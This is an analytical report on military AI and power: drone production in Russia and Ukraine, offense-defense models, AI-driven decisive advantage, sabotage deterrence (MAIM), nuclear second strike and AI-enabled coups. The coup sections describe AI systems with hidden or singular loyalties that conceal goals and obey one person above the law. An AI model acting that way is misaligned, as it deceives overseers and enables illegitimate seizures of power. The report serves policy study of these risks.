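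Judging by orders, American drone production looks small by comparison. The Pentagon's latest order from the Ukrainian company F-Drones was for 1,320 FPV drones. If Ukraine's factories met the official plan of seven million drones a year, they would make that many in less than two hours. Counting drones overstates the strength of countries that make cheap ones, however. The Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019 cost as much as 260,000 FPV drones at an assumed $500 each, and did a job that none of them could. American strength lies in aircraft, satellites, submarines and chips, which a count of small drones leaves out.

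Where a drone's parts come from matters as much as where workers assemble it. Russia and Ukraine both built their fleets of small drones largely with Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and China has restricted exports of some drone components since 2023. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says that the country has localised component production, but confirming that would require a breakdown by part, including the magnets inside the motors and the chips on the circuit boards. Ukrainian companies' share of the weapons that the procurement agency contracts for rose from 46 to 82 percent in a year, but a drone from a Ukrainian company counts as Ukrainian even if most of its parts are Chinese. A small state that replaced soldiers with drones might therefore need fewer recruits but depend on a foreign supplier that could cut it off.

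### What happens when both sides build more

If both sides add machines, one may still gain more than the other. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance between attack and defence by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. This balance affects the ranking of states because a weak state can keep its territory if attacking costs much more than defending.

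*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. In its model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. The attacker needs more force than the defender at the point of attack, but only so many troops or vehicles can be used effectively in one place.

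Suppose a front has ten sectors, each with room for 1,000 robots a side, and an attacker loses two robots for every defending robot it meets. If each side has 2,000 robots, the defender puts 200 in each sector. The attacker sends 1,000 into each of two sectors and loses 400 in each, so 1,200 attacking robots break through in total. The table shows what happens as both sides grow equally.

| Robots on each side | Defenders in each sector | Attackers that break through |
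|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can push a bigger force through gaps in the defense, but the defender benefits later, once it has enough forces to close those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany's defeat of France in 1940 might have gone differently if both sides had spent twice as much, because France had not extended its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They assume that every sector is alike and that no reinforcements arrive during a battle, but they find the same basic pattern when they relax such assumptions.

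A state's ranking could depend more on whether it has enough machines to fill its front than on its total number of machines. A country with a long border and few people may never have enough soldiers to do this, but it might be able to afford enough machines. A country with a short border could reach that point sooner. Drone surveillance would also help, because a defender who can see an attack gathering doesn't need to guard every sector equally.

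With missiles, by contrast, growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce three hits on average, and a hundred produce thirty. To stop this, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They consider it plausible but far from certain that a large enough swarm of defensive drones could manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

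A small state could thus become safer on its border while its cities became more exposed. Long-range attacks like Russia's on Ukraine favour the bigger producer. *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones* (UNN, 2026) reports the Ukrainian general Syrskyi's estimate in January that Russia was making more than 400 long-range drones a day. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence said in October that Russia's drone order for the year exceeded 100,000, and called it a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. President Zelensky said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in making its allies worry about air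 defence, but these estimates all suggest that Russia is producing drones on a large scale.

Zachary Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives further reasons to expect machines to help defenders on land. A defensive weapon doesn't have to move, so it should be cheaper, and it can wait on ground that its owner knows. Machine vision often fails when the weather, plants or buildings differ from its training data, which is a bigger problem for an invader. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9 combat robot struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. Kallenborn also sees advantages for attackers, who could send cheap swarms to destroy air defences before risking crewed aircraft, and he leaves the overall effect open.

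If machines gave defenders a large advantage, small states would be safer and could spend less on arms. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because a modest force is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes large forces and any war is large too. A weak state with a small budget would struggle most to afford those forces. A partial shift in the balance from defence towards attack could therefore hurt small states even if they never lost a battle.

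### How far has Ukraine made up for Russia's numbers?

Russia has roughly four times as many people as Ukraine, the same ratio as in the model, but its economy is many times larger, so the two never had equal capital. Ukraine has closed part of that gap with other countries' money. It asked its partners for $60 billion in military support and investment in 2026, and the European Union approved loans of up to $104 billion, according to TechRadar. A deputy defence minister, who was asking for money at the time, told NATO legislators that Ukraine could make 20 million military drones a year if allies paid for them. Ukraine's experience is therefore much weaker evidence of what a smaller state could do alone than of what it can do with rich allies.

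With that help, Ukraine seems to have matched Russia in small drones despite having a far smaller economy. It planned about as many for 2026 as Russia reportedly did, and Syrskyi claimed in May that Ukraine's advantage in FPV drones was growing. He also said that for five months in a row Ukrainian drone units alone had put more Russian soldiers out of action than Russia had recruited. If that were true and lasted, Russia's larger population would be of little use to it. But the claim comes from one side, and Censor.NET's report uses the word "neutralized", which may include wounded soldiers who later return to the front.

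Drones have done less to help Ukraine regain territory. They inflict heavy losses on Russian forces that advance, but they haven't driven Russia out of the land it occupies, and the offensive that regained ground around Lyman still needed infantry. Firsov says that Russia also still uses infantry to seize ground, though its assault groups once numbered in the dozens and now often consist of a few people. Soldiers die in these assaults, and a country with more people can keep them up for longer.

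Russia has more people to recruit from than Ukraine, which helps it in the drone war as well. Its drone forces had 80,000 people in January 2026, and UNN reported that it planned to increase them to 165,500 during the year and almost 210,000 by 2030. If Russia met both its manufacturing and its recruitment targets for 2026, it would make about 44 FPV drones that year for each member of those forces, or less than one a week. Other units fly FPV drones too, and the drone forces have other jobs, so this ratio doesn't show how many people each drone needs. But Russia evidently expects to need many more people as it builds more drones.

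## Could one state use military AI to dominate the rest?

Russia and Ukraine fight with drones of similar quality, so each tries to build more of them. Some researchers expect advanced AI to produce a much more unequal contest, in which one state's weapons improve so fast that no rival can resist it or catch up. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The argument usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and then moves to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people at nearly all of them.

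The argument has four steps. AI takes over research, including research on AI, so a small lead in AI grows. The leader uses its AI researchers to invent weapons that nobody else has. Automated factories then build those weapons in large numbers. Meanwhile rivals fail to copy the technology or stop the leader in time.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, expects the lead to grow through what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state could reach superintelligence soon after starting one. This assumes that a shortage of researchers is the main limit on AI progress. If progress also depends on experiments that use scarce computing power, a million AI researchers would spend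 much of their time waiting for results.

On weapons, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company whose new model could do the work of a million programmers as good as the best 1 percent. Jim Mitre works at RAND and was summarising a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Their five problems are:

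- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage
- a broader shift in what makes states powerful
- non-experts who can make dangerous weapons with AI's help
- AI systems that act outside human control
- instability, because states may fight over what they think a rival is about to achieve

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. Such a weapon is software and needs no factory, so it could arrive quickly, but a physical weapon would take longer. Suppose a new missile takes three years to design, three to test, and four to build the factory and train the crews. AI that designed it overnight would cut the total from ten years to seven. To cut it much further, the leading state would also need machines that tested weapons and built factories faster than people do.

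The advantage from a head start then depends on how fast those factories multiply. The table assumes that two states follow the same path, but one starts later.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output if its rival is 6 months behind | Leader's output if its rival is a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times its rival's | 1.02 times its rival's |
| 1 year | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times |
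| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, compares the effect to cyclists on a descent, who spread out as they speed up although the time between them stays the same. A gap of months that hardly matters at today's growth rates would be overwhelming if output doubled every month. Whether the leader could dominate therefore depends heavily on the doubling time. Forethought, in its work on whether a single company could outgrow the world, estimated that physical capital, such as machines and factories, would double about once a year soon after AGI. A six-month lead would then give the leader 41 percent more output, a real advantage but far from domination. Forethought later considered faster doubling more plausible if AI had first greatly improved itself.

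### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the starting point is that ordinary exponential growth keeps the relative size of economies constant. If AI and robots can do all the work, though, a country can use its output to make more workers, who make more output, and its growth may keep speeding up. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

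Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent, and at first they grow at 6 and 4 percent a year. The larger bloc would have 69 percent of world output after ten years and 93 percent after sixteen. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

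The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That holds only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

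The leading country would also have to give up some trade, and no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third for a while. It thinks a government might accept that if output were doubling every year or faster, since growth would soon make up the loss.

Forethought finds the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. A German manufacturer might use an American AI system to learn to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many such sales, which would hurt its own economy. Current American policy favors exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says the Trump administration is seeking global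 dominance through technology exports. Such exports help other countries learn. Forethought thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try to outgrow its rivals, by extending the controls on chip exports to China.

There is little sign yet of the growth this would require. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists it surveyed gave its most rapid scenario of AI progress a 14 percent chance. A RAND simulation of the years 2025 to 2045 found that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year would then double about every 12 years, while Forethought's argument requires it to double at least every couple of years.

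Rivals could also catch up with the leader once technology reached its limits. Forethought suggests that the leader might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought calls the whole analysis speculative, and the analysis leaves out what rivals might do by force.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the leader

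Some rivals could respond by force even if they had fallen far behind, because they have nuclear weapons. A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Russia and the United States, for example, keep missiles on submarines as well as on land. An enemy with better tanks, aircraft or robots might still lose its largest cities even if it won every battle, so it has a strong reason not to push such a state into using its nuclear weapons.

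Nuclear weapons don't prevent every defeat. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has none, seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia did not use its own. AI's effect therefore depends on which kind of deterrence a state relies on. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same point. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, distinguishes two outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leader would overpower rivals in everything short of nuclear war. Under a "strategic monopoly", it could also disarm them or stop their missiles, leaving nothing to restrain it.

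To get a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to disarm its rival almost perfectly. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attacker destroys each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 5 percent. If missile defences then stopped each survivor with a probability of 90 percent, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one got through. Real failures would not be independent, since an attacker that missed one submarine would miss all the warheads on board. But a method that found one submarine might find every other one too, so the example doesn't show how likely success would be with a technology that doesn't exist.

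### Could AI find and stop a rival's nuclear forces?

Missile submarines are the hardest forces to destroy because they are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which AI would combine readings from many sensors to find the submarines. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, because early Soviet models were noisy. But light and radio waves travel poorly through seawater, and software can't recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. No navy has publicly shown that it can follow quiet submarines continuously across an open ocean.

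Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry nuclear missiles, are easier to see but don't stay still. In the Gulf War of 1991, American-led aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a later survey for the US Air Force found no firm proof that they had destroyed any. Satellites and image recognition are much better now, and AI can search far more pictures than analysts can. But a launcher that drove at 50 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres, if the roads allowed it. An attacker would need to watch every launcher almost continuously, or have weapons that could search for it on arrival. AI could also help the defender place decoys and choose routes, so it isn't obvious which side would gain more. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) describe this contest between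 hiding and finding as one of four that AI could reshape.

The most direct evidence is on missile defence, and it is discouraging for the attacker. American interceptors built to stop intercontinental missiles have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests, even though the testers plan these in advance. Better software might help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can respond by building more missiles.

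A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders would not require the attacker to find the weapons. But Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can cut those systems off from outside networks. He thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon before its rival noticed, and might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Isolation isn't complete protection, since the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet. But Stuxnet damaged machines gradually, whereas a disarming attack would have to work everywhere at once, and the attacker could not test it on the real system. The cyberattack in Mitre's example would stop only the victim's cyber retaliation, not its missiles.

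In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that a government would be more likely to adopt risky automation if it doubted that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Russia, for example, was developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that would be harder to recall than a crewed bomber. They also thought that careful automation could make nuclear forces more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. Since fear of a disarming attack is enough to encourage risky automation, AI could make nuclear accidents more likely long before it gave any state a strategic monopoly.

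### The proposal to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects a rival to gain a strategic monopoly has a reason to act while it still can. In the example of the disputed province, suppose that A and B each have an even chance of winning today, but that A is about to develop AI that will raise its chance to 0.95. To avoid a war now, B would concede up to 0.5 of the province plus its own expected losses from fighting. A will later demand at least 0.95 minus its own losses. One lasting division can satisfy both only if their combined losses from war are at least 0.45. Losses from a nuclear war would be far larger than that, so B would hesitate to start one, but sabotage might let B stop A with much smaller losses.

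Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers will sabotage rivals' bids for AI dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with spying and covert interference in a rival's AI training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Because each state could disrupt the others, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree in advance on what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify what they are doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed using force against AI projects in 2023, as part of an international moratorium that members would enforce with airstrikes on data centres if necessary, according to *Refining MAIM* from the Machine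 Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group.

The MIRI analysis concludes that MAIM as first proposed does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a government may not know when to act. It may also be unable to see how far a secret project has got. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments could use fully automated AI research as a red line, and that threats can deter without a precise one. David Abecassis thinks such research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for governments to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years.

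A more basic objection is that the threat of sabotage may not change a rival's choice. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state pressing on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that sabotage would slow it anyway. This reply holds only as long as sabotage succeeds, and developers could make that harder by spreading training across many sites or putting it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think, however, that today's largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to hide easily.

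The attacker would also risk a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons then and was much weaker than the United States is now.

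Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

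Other researchers want to lower the stakes instead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons and develop ways to counter them. A state that could survive being second would have less reason to attack the leader. This approach seems a sounder basis for policy than sabotage because it remains useful even if the feared weapon never arrives, but it would offer little protection against a true strategic monopoly.

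### How large is the American lead over China?

A state would need a large lead in AI before it could try to dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, and in September of that year Hendrycks and Khoja also accepted that the two were probably only months apart. These estimates predate the AI models of 2026, so they don't show the current gap. They also compare only the countries' best models, not how many copies each country can run.

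The lead has lasted partly because American companies have had more and better chips. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power could keep China from competing even if it had the same models. But copying helps China keep up. Forethought says the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. It adds that when the American company OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which made similar systems much easier to build. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal a finished model if it wanted to. A country that copies can stay a few months behind for years, and that gap would matter little unless growth sped up as in the table above.

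A lead in models also takes time to become a lead in weapons. Mitre, citing Horowitz, told the senators that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to invent it. Heitzenrater and colleagues likewise find that American forces might have to change how they operate to benefit from AI. So far the United States has been slow, as its Replicator programme showed, and China has the larger drone industry. If China got a capability six months after the United States but took two years to field it, while the United States took three, China would have the weapon six months earlier. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar argument about whole economies, that countries slower to reach advanced AI could pull ahead later if they manage its risks better.

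AI models can be turned into weapons fastest in cyber operations, where a small team can start using a new tool within days. A six-month lead in models could therefore matter a lot there but little in drones, ships or missile defence.

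## Would automated forces make coups easier?

In those rivalries each state acted as a single player, but people inside a state also compete to control it. A coup is the most abrupt way to seize control, and so far plotters have needed soldiers' help. Automated forces would change how many people have to take part and how many could refuse. That change would affect an officer plotting against the government very differently from a president plotting against parliament.

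### Why soldiers join a coup or stand aside

A coup rarely needs a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh (2014) explains why other forces so often stay out. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what the others choose. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh argues that soldiers on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. So each officer tries to guess what the rest will do.

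Suppose an officer gains 1 point by ending up on the winning side and loses 10 by ending up on the losing one. If he doesn't care who governs, he should join a coup whenever he thinks it has a better than even chance. If he also values keeping his oath at 4 points, he should join only if he thinks its chance is above 68 percent. So if he is 80 percent sure that the plotters will win, he joins them despite his loyalty, and that makes their victory more likely. The numbers are invented, and real officers can also stay neutral, but the example shows why a coup can succeed even if most of the army dislikes it.

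Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the national broadcaster and the airport. The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) describes these as the three standard targets of coups in the region. Whoever holds the broadcaster can tell every barracks in the country that their side has won.

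Singh based his theory on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed the book, thought the data valuable even to readers who reject the theory. One weakness of the interviews is that people who joined a coup may prefer to say later that they followed the crowd. But the theory fits what is known about stable democracies. Forethought thinks that they rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Soldiers rely on that expectation to coordinate, and it could fail even if they all stayed loyal. An officer who thinks the others have joined a coup may then join it himself.

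### How many coups succeed

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) checked and combined 14 earlier datasets. They count a coup attempt when soldiers or other elites inside the state illegally and openly try to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as having failed. The dataset contains 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which just under half (227) succeeded. Only 12 of the attempts were in Europe.

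Attempts have become rarer since the 1960s. *Coups and regimes*, a working paper that uses a later version of the same data, counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* also counts 245 successes, up to 2024. If the earlier entries have not changed, there were 34 attempts in the 14 years after 2010, about two or three a year, compared with more than seven a year before. These totals may change, because Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would soon revise the data substantially.

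A coup success rate of one half overstates the average plotter's chances, because plotters who expect to fail usually don't begin. Powell and Thyne count only open attempts, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression, while the Cline Center's *Coup D'état Project* also counts thwarted conspiracies. Automation could change how many plots become open attempts as well as how many attempts succeed, and the success rate alone wouldn't show the first effect.

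Powell and Thyne also leave out executive coups, in which the sitting leader seizes powers that belong to parliament or the courts. They removed 52 such events from their sources. Their count could therefore keep falling even if executive coups became more common.

### A guard strong enough to take over

The guardianship dilemma is the ruler's side of the same problem, and Niger shows how hard it is to escape. General Abdourahamane Tiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Three years later some of his own soldiers attacked him, and he relied on Russia's Africa Corps to defeat them. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* concludes that the main threat to his rule now comes from inside the army, not from civilian opponents. Foreign troops are less likely than local officers to want the presidency, but a ruler who relies on them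 also depends on the government that sent them.

A ruler who replaced human guards with machines would no longer have guards who might want to take power, but the technicians and suppliers who could change the machines' software would gain some of the power the guards had held.

The political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that the dilemma is less severe than it looks when a country has a dangerous enemy. Officers who overthrow their government then have to fight that enemy themselves, so a serious foreign threat can make them more loyal. The risk is greatest when the officers think the threat is smaller than the ruler does. Automation might weaken this restraint. A coup usually divides a human army and leaves it weaker against an enemy, but a plotter who seized an automated force intact could immediately use it to defend the country.

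### What the soldiers did in Seoul

A South Korean president recently depended on soldiers who did not fully cooperate. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared emergency martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. The troops had orders to drag lawmakers out, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, but they hesitated when citizens blocked them with bare hands, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. At about 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and he lifted it at 4:30 a.m., according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*.

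The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none. The judges attributed the speed of the Assembly's vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their task passively, and did not count that speed in Yoon's favour (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). They also rejected his argument that martial law had been too short to do harm (U.S.-Asia Law Institute, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

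In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges said that "the core of this case lies in sending the military to the National Assembly", as The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reported. Yoon maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition, and an appeals court will rule on his case on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

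How much the soldiers' reluctance mattered is debatable. The Carnegie Endowment credits the protesters and the lawmakers who got past the barriers. But the lawmakers could not have voted if the troops had cleared the chamber, and the troops might have cleared it if nobody had stood in their way. According to the Boston Globe, these paratroopers belonged to a generation that learned about the country's earlier military rulers from films and novels. Software would hold back in a similar way only if its developers designed it to.

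The machines available in 2026 could not have done the soldiers' job that night. Yoon's plan required dragging lawmakers out of a building alive, and no robot in use can remove people who resist without badly hurting them. Drones could have threatened the entrances, but to use them Yoon would have had to be ready to kill members of parliament, including his own supporters. Soldiers' reluctance matters a great deal when a leader wants to use limited force against civilians, which is what machines do worst.

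Drones did play a part in the preparations. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in a separate case, over drones he secretly sent to Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The drone flights went ahead, while the operation that put soldiers in front of a crowd faltered. This is only one comparison, and the drone crews may not have known the flights' purpose, but it suggests that a leader can get small, remote and secret operations carried out more easily than large public ones.

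### How AI could replace the accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country without winning human supporters. They think this could happen in established democracies too. Their argument rests on three dangers:

- Singular loyalty means that an AI system obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for.
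- Hidden loyalty means that a system appears to serve its institution while it really serves someone else.
- Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI, which gives them planning, hacking and weapons design that nobody else can match.

Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be loyal to one leader by default, because armed forces and the public would press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has an ordinary reason to want machines that obey. A war could also rush an army into using systems that nobody had examined properly.

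Forethought derives from these dangers four ways someone could use military AI to take power. The table compares what each one assumes with the situation in late 2026.

| Route | What would have to be true first | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A command structure that favours one person | Autonomous weapons make up a large part of the force and put one leader's orders above the law | People still steer nearly all ground robots, and human operators answer for the legality of what weapons do |
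| Hidden loyalty | Autonomous weapons are widespread, and inspectors can't find the loyalty | Researchers have built AI systems that conceal a goal, but only as demonstrations |
| Hacking | Autonomous weapons are widespread and share weaknesses, and the attacker is far better at hacking than the defenders | Armed forces have weak cyber defences, but too few of their weapons are autonomous to give a hacker an army |
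| Secret build-up | A small group alone has AI that designs advanced weapons, and robots that build them without workers | Small drones are cheap to mass-produce, but the factories need people and imported parts |

The first three routes all need an army that has already replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous weapons, and no army is close to that. They don't need full automation, though: if a few battalions can carry out a coup, an automated force of that size might be enough, provided the rest of the army stood aside.

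A command structure that favours one person seems the most likely of the four, because it needs no deception or technical breakthrough. Forethought notes that designers build today's military AI to follow instructions and leave legal judgement to its human operators. If an army later removed the operators and changed nothing else, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order, even though no one had decided to build a force that would obey one.

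Writing the rule "obey only lawful orders" into the software would help less than it seems, because people may disagree about what is lawful when the order arrives. South Korea's president signed a martial law decree, the Assembly voted it down a few hours later, and the verdict in his insurrection trial came 443 days after the declaration. An AI system that received an order at midnight would have had to judge whether it was lawful long before the court ruled. Forethought also expects military leaders to use AI to prepare persuasive legal justifications for their orders.

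Hidden loyalty is harder to assess. In April 2025 Forethought judged that researchers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI systems, and that planting it in a prominent system without colleagues noticing would be very difficult. It expected both obstacles to weaken as AI took over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would see what went into a new system. It also expected detection methods to improve, so it is unclear whether hiding or detecting loyalties will be easier in the long run. The danger would be greatest if one developer were so far ahead that only its own staff could inspect its systems.

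The secret build-up is the only route that would work without the armed forces already being automated, but it requires the most advanced AI. A group would need AI far better at inventing weapons than the government's, and robots able to replace the factory workers who might report it. It would also have to obtain electricity, materials and buildings without being investigated. Russell's remark that a terrorist group could not hide a plant making millions of drones applies here too, though a large company that already ran robot factories would have less to hide.

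AI could also help a coup that used no robots. If most officers asked the same AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could influence what they believed about each other. By Singh's reasoning, this would be more useful to plotters than controlling the television studio, because each officer would think the advice was private and independent.

### Twenty units and one illegal order

To see what changes when many units run the same software, first suppose that 20 units receive an illegal order and each independently obeys with probability 0.3. On average, six obey. The chance that exactly k obey is C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of 20. Adding this up for k from 10 to 20 gives about a 5 percent chance that at least half obey.

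Now suppose that all 20 units run one AI model, and that the model also has a 0.3 chance of obeying the order. An average of six units still obey, but each time either all of them do or none do. All 20 obey 30 percent of the time, compared with about one time in 29 billion when units decide separately. The software is more dangerous than the soldiers only because all its units make the same decision, so the others can't make up for one unit's mistake.

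Soldiers don't decide independently, however. If Singh is right, they watch each other and follow whoever seems to be winning. Suppose the plotters have a one in four chance of convincing everyone that they have won, and each unit obeys with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. Each unit's overall chance of obeying is still 0.3 (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the chance that at least half of the units obey is now 25 percent. The table compares this with other arrangements, including forces that use more than one model.

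| How the 20 units decide | At least 10 obey | At least 5 obey |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 5% | 76% |
| Soldiers follow each other | 25% | 28% |
| All run one model | 30% | 30% |
| Two models, ten units each | 51% | 51% |
| Five models, four units each | 16% | 47% |

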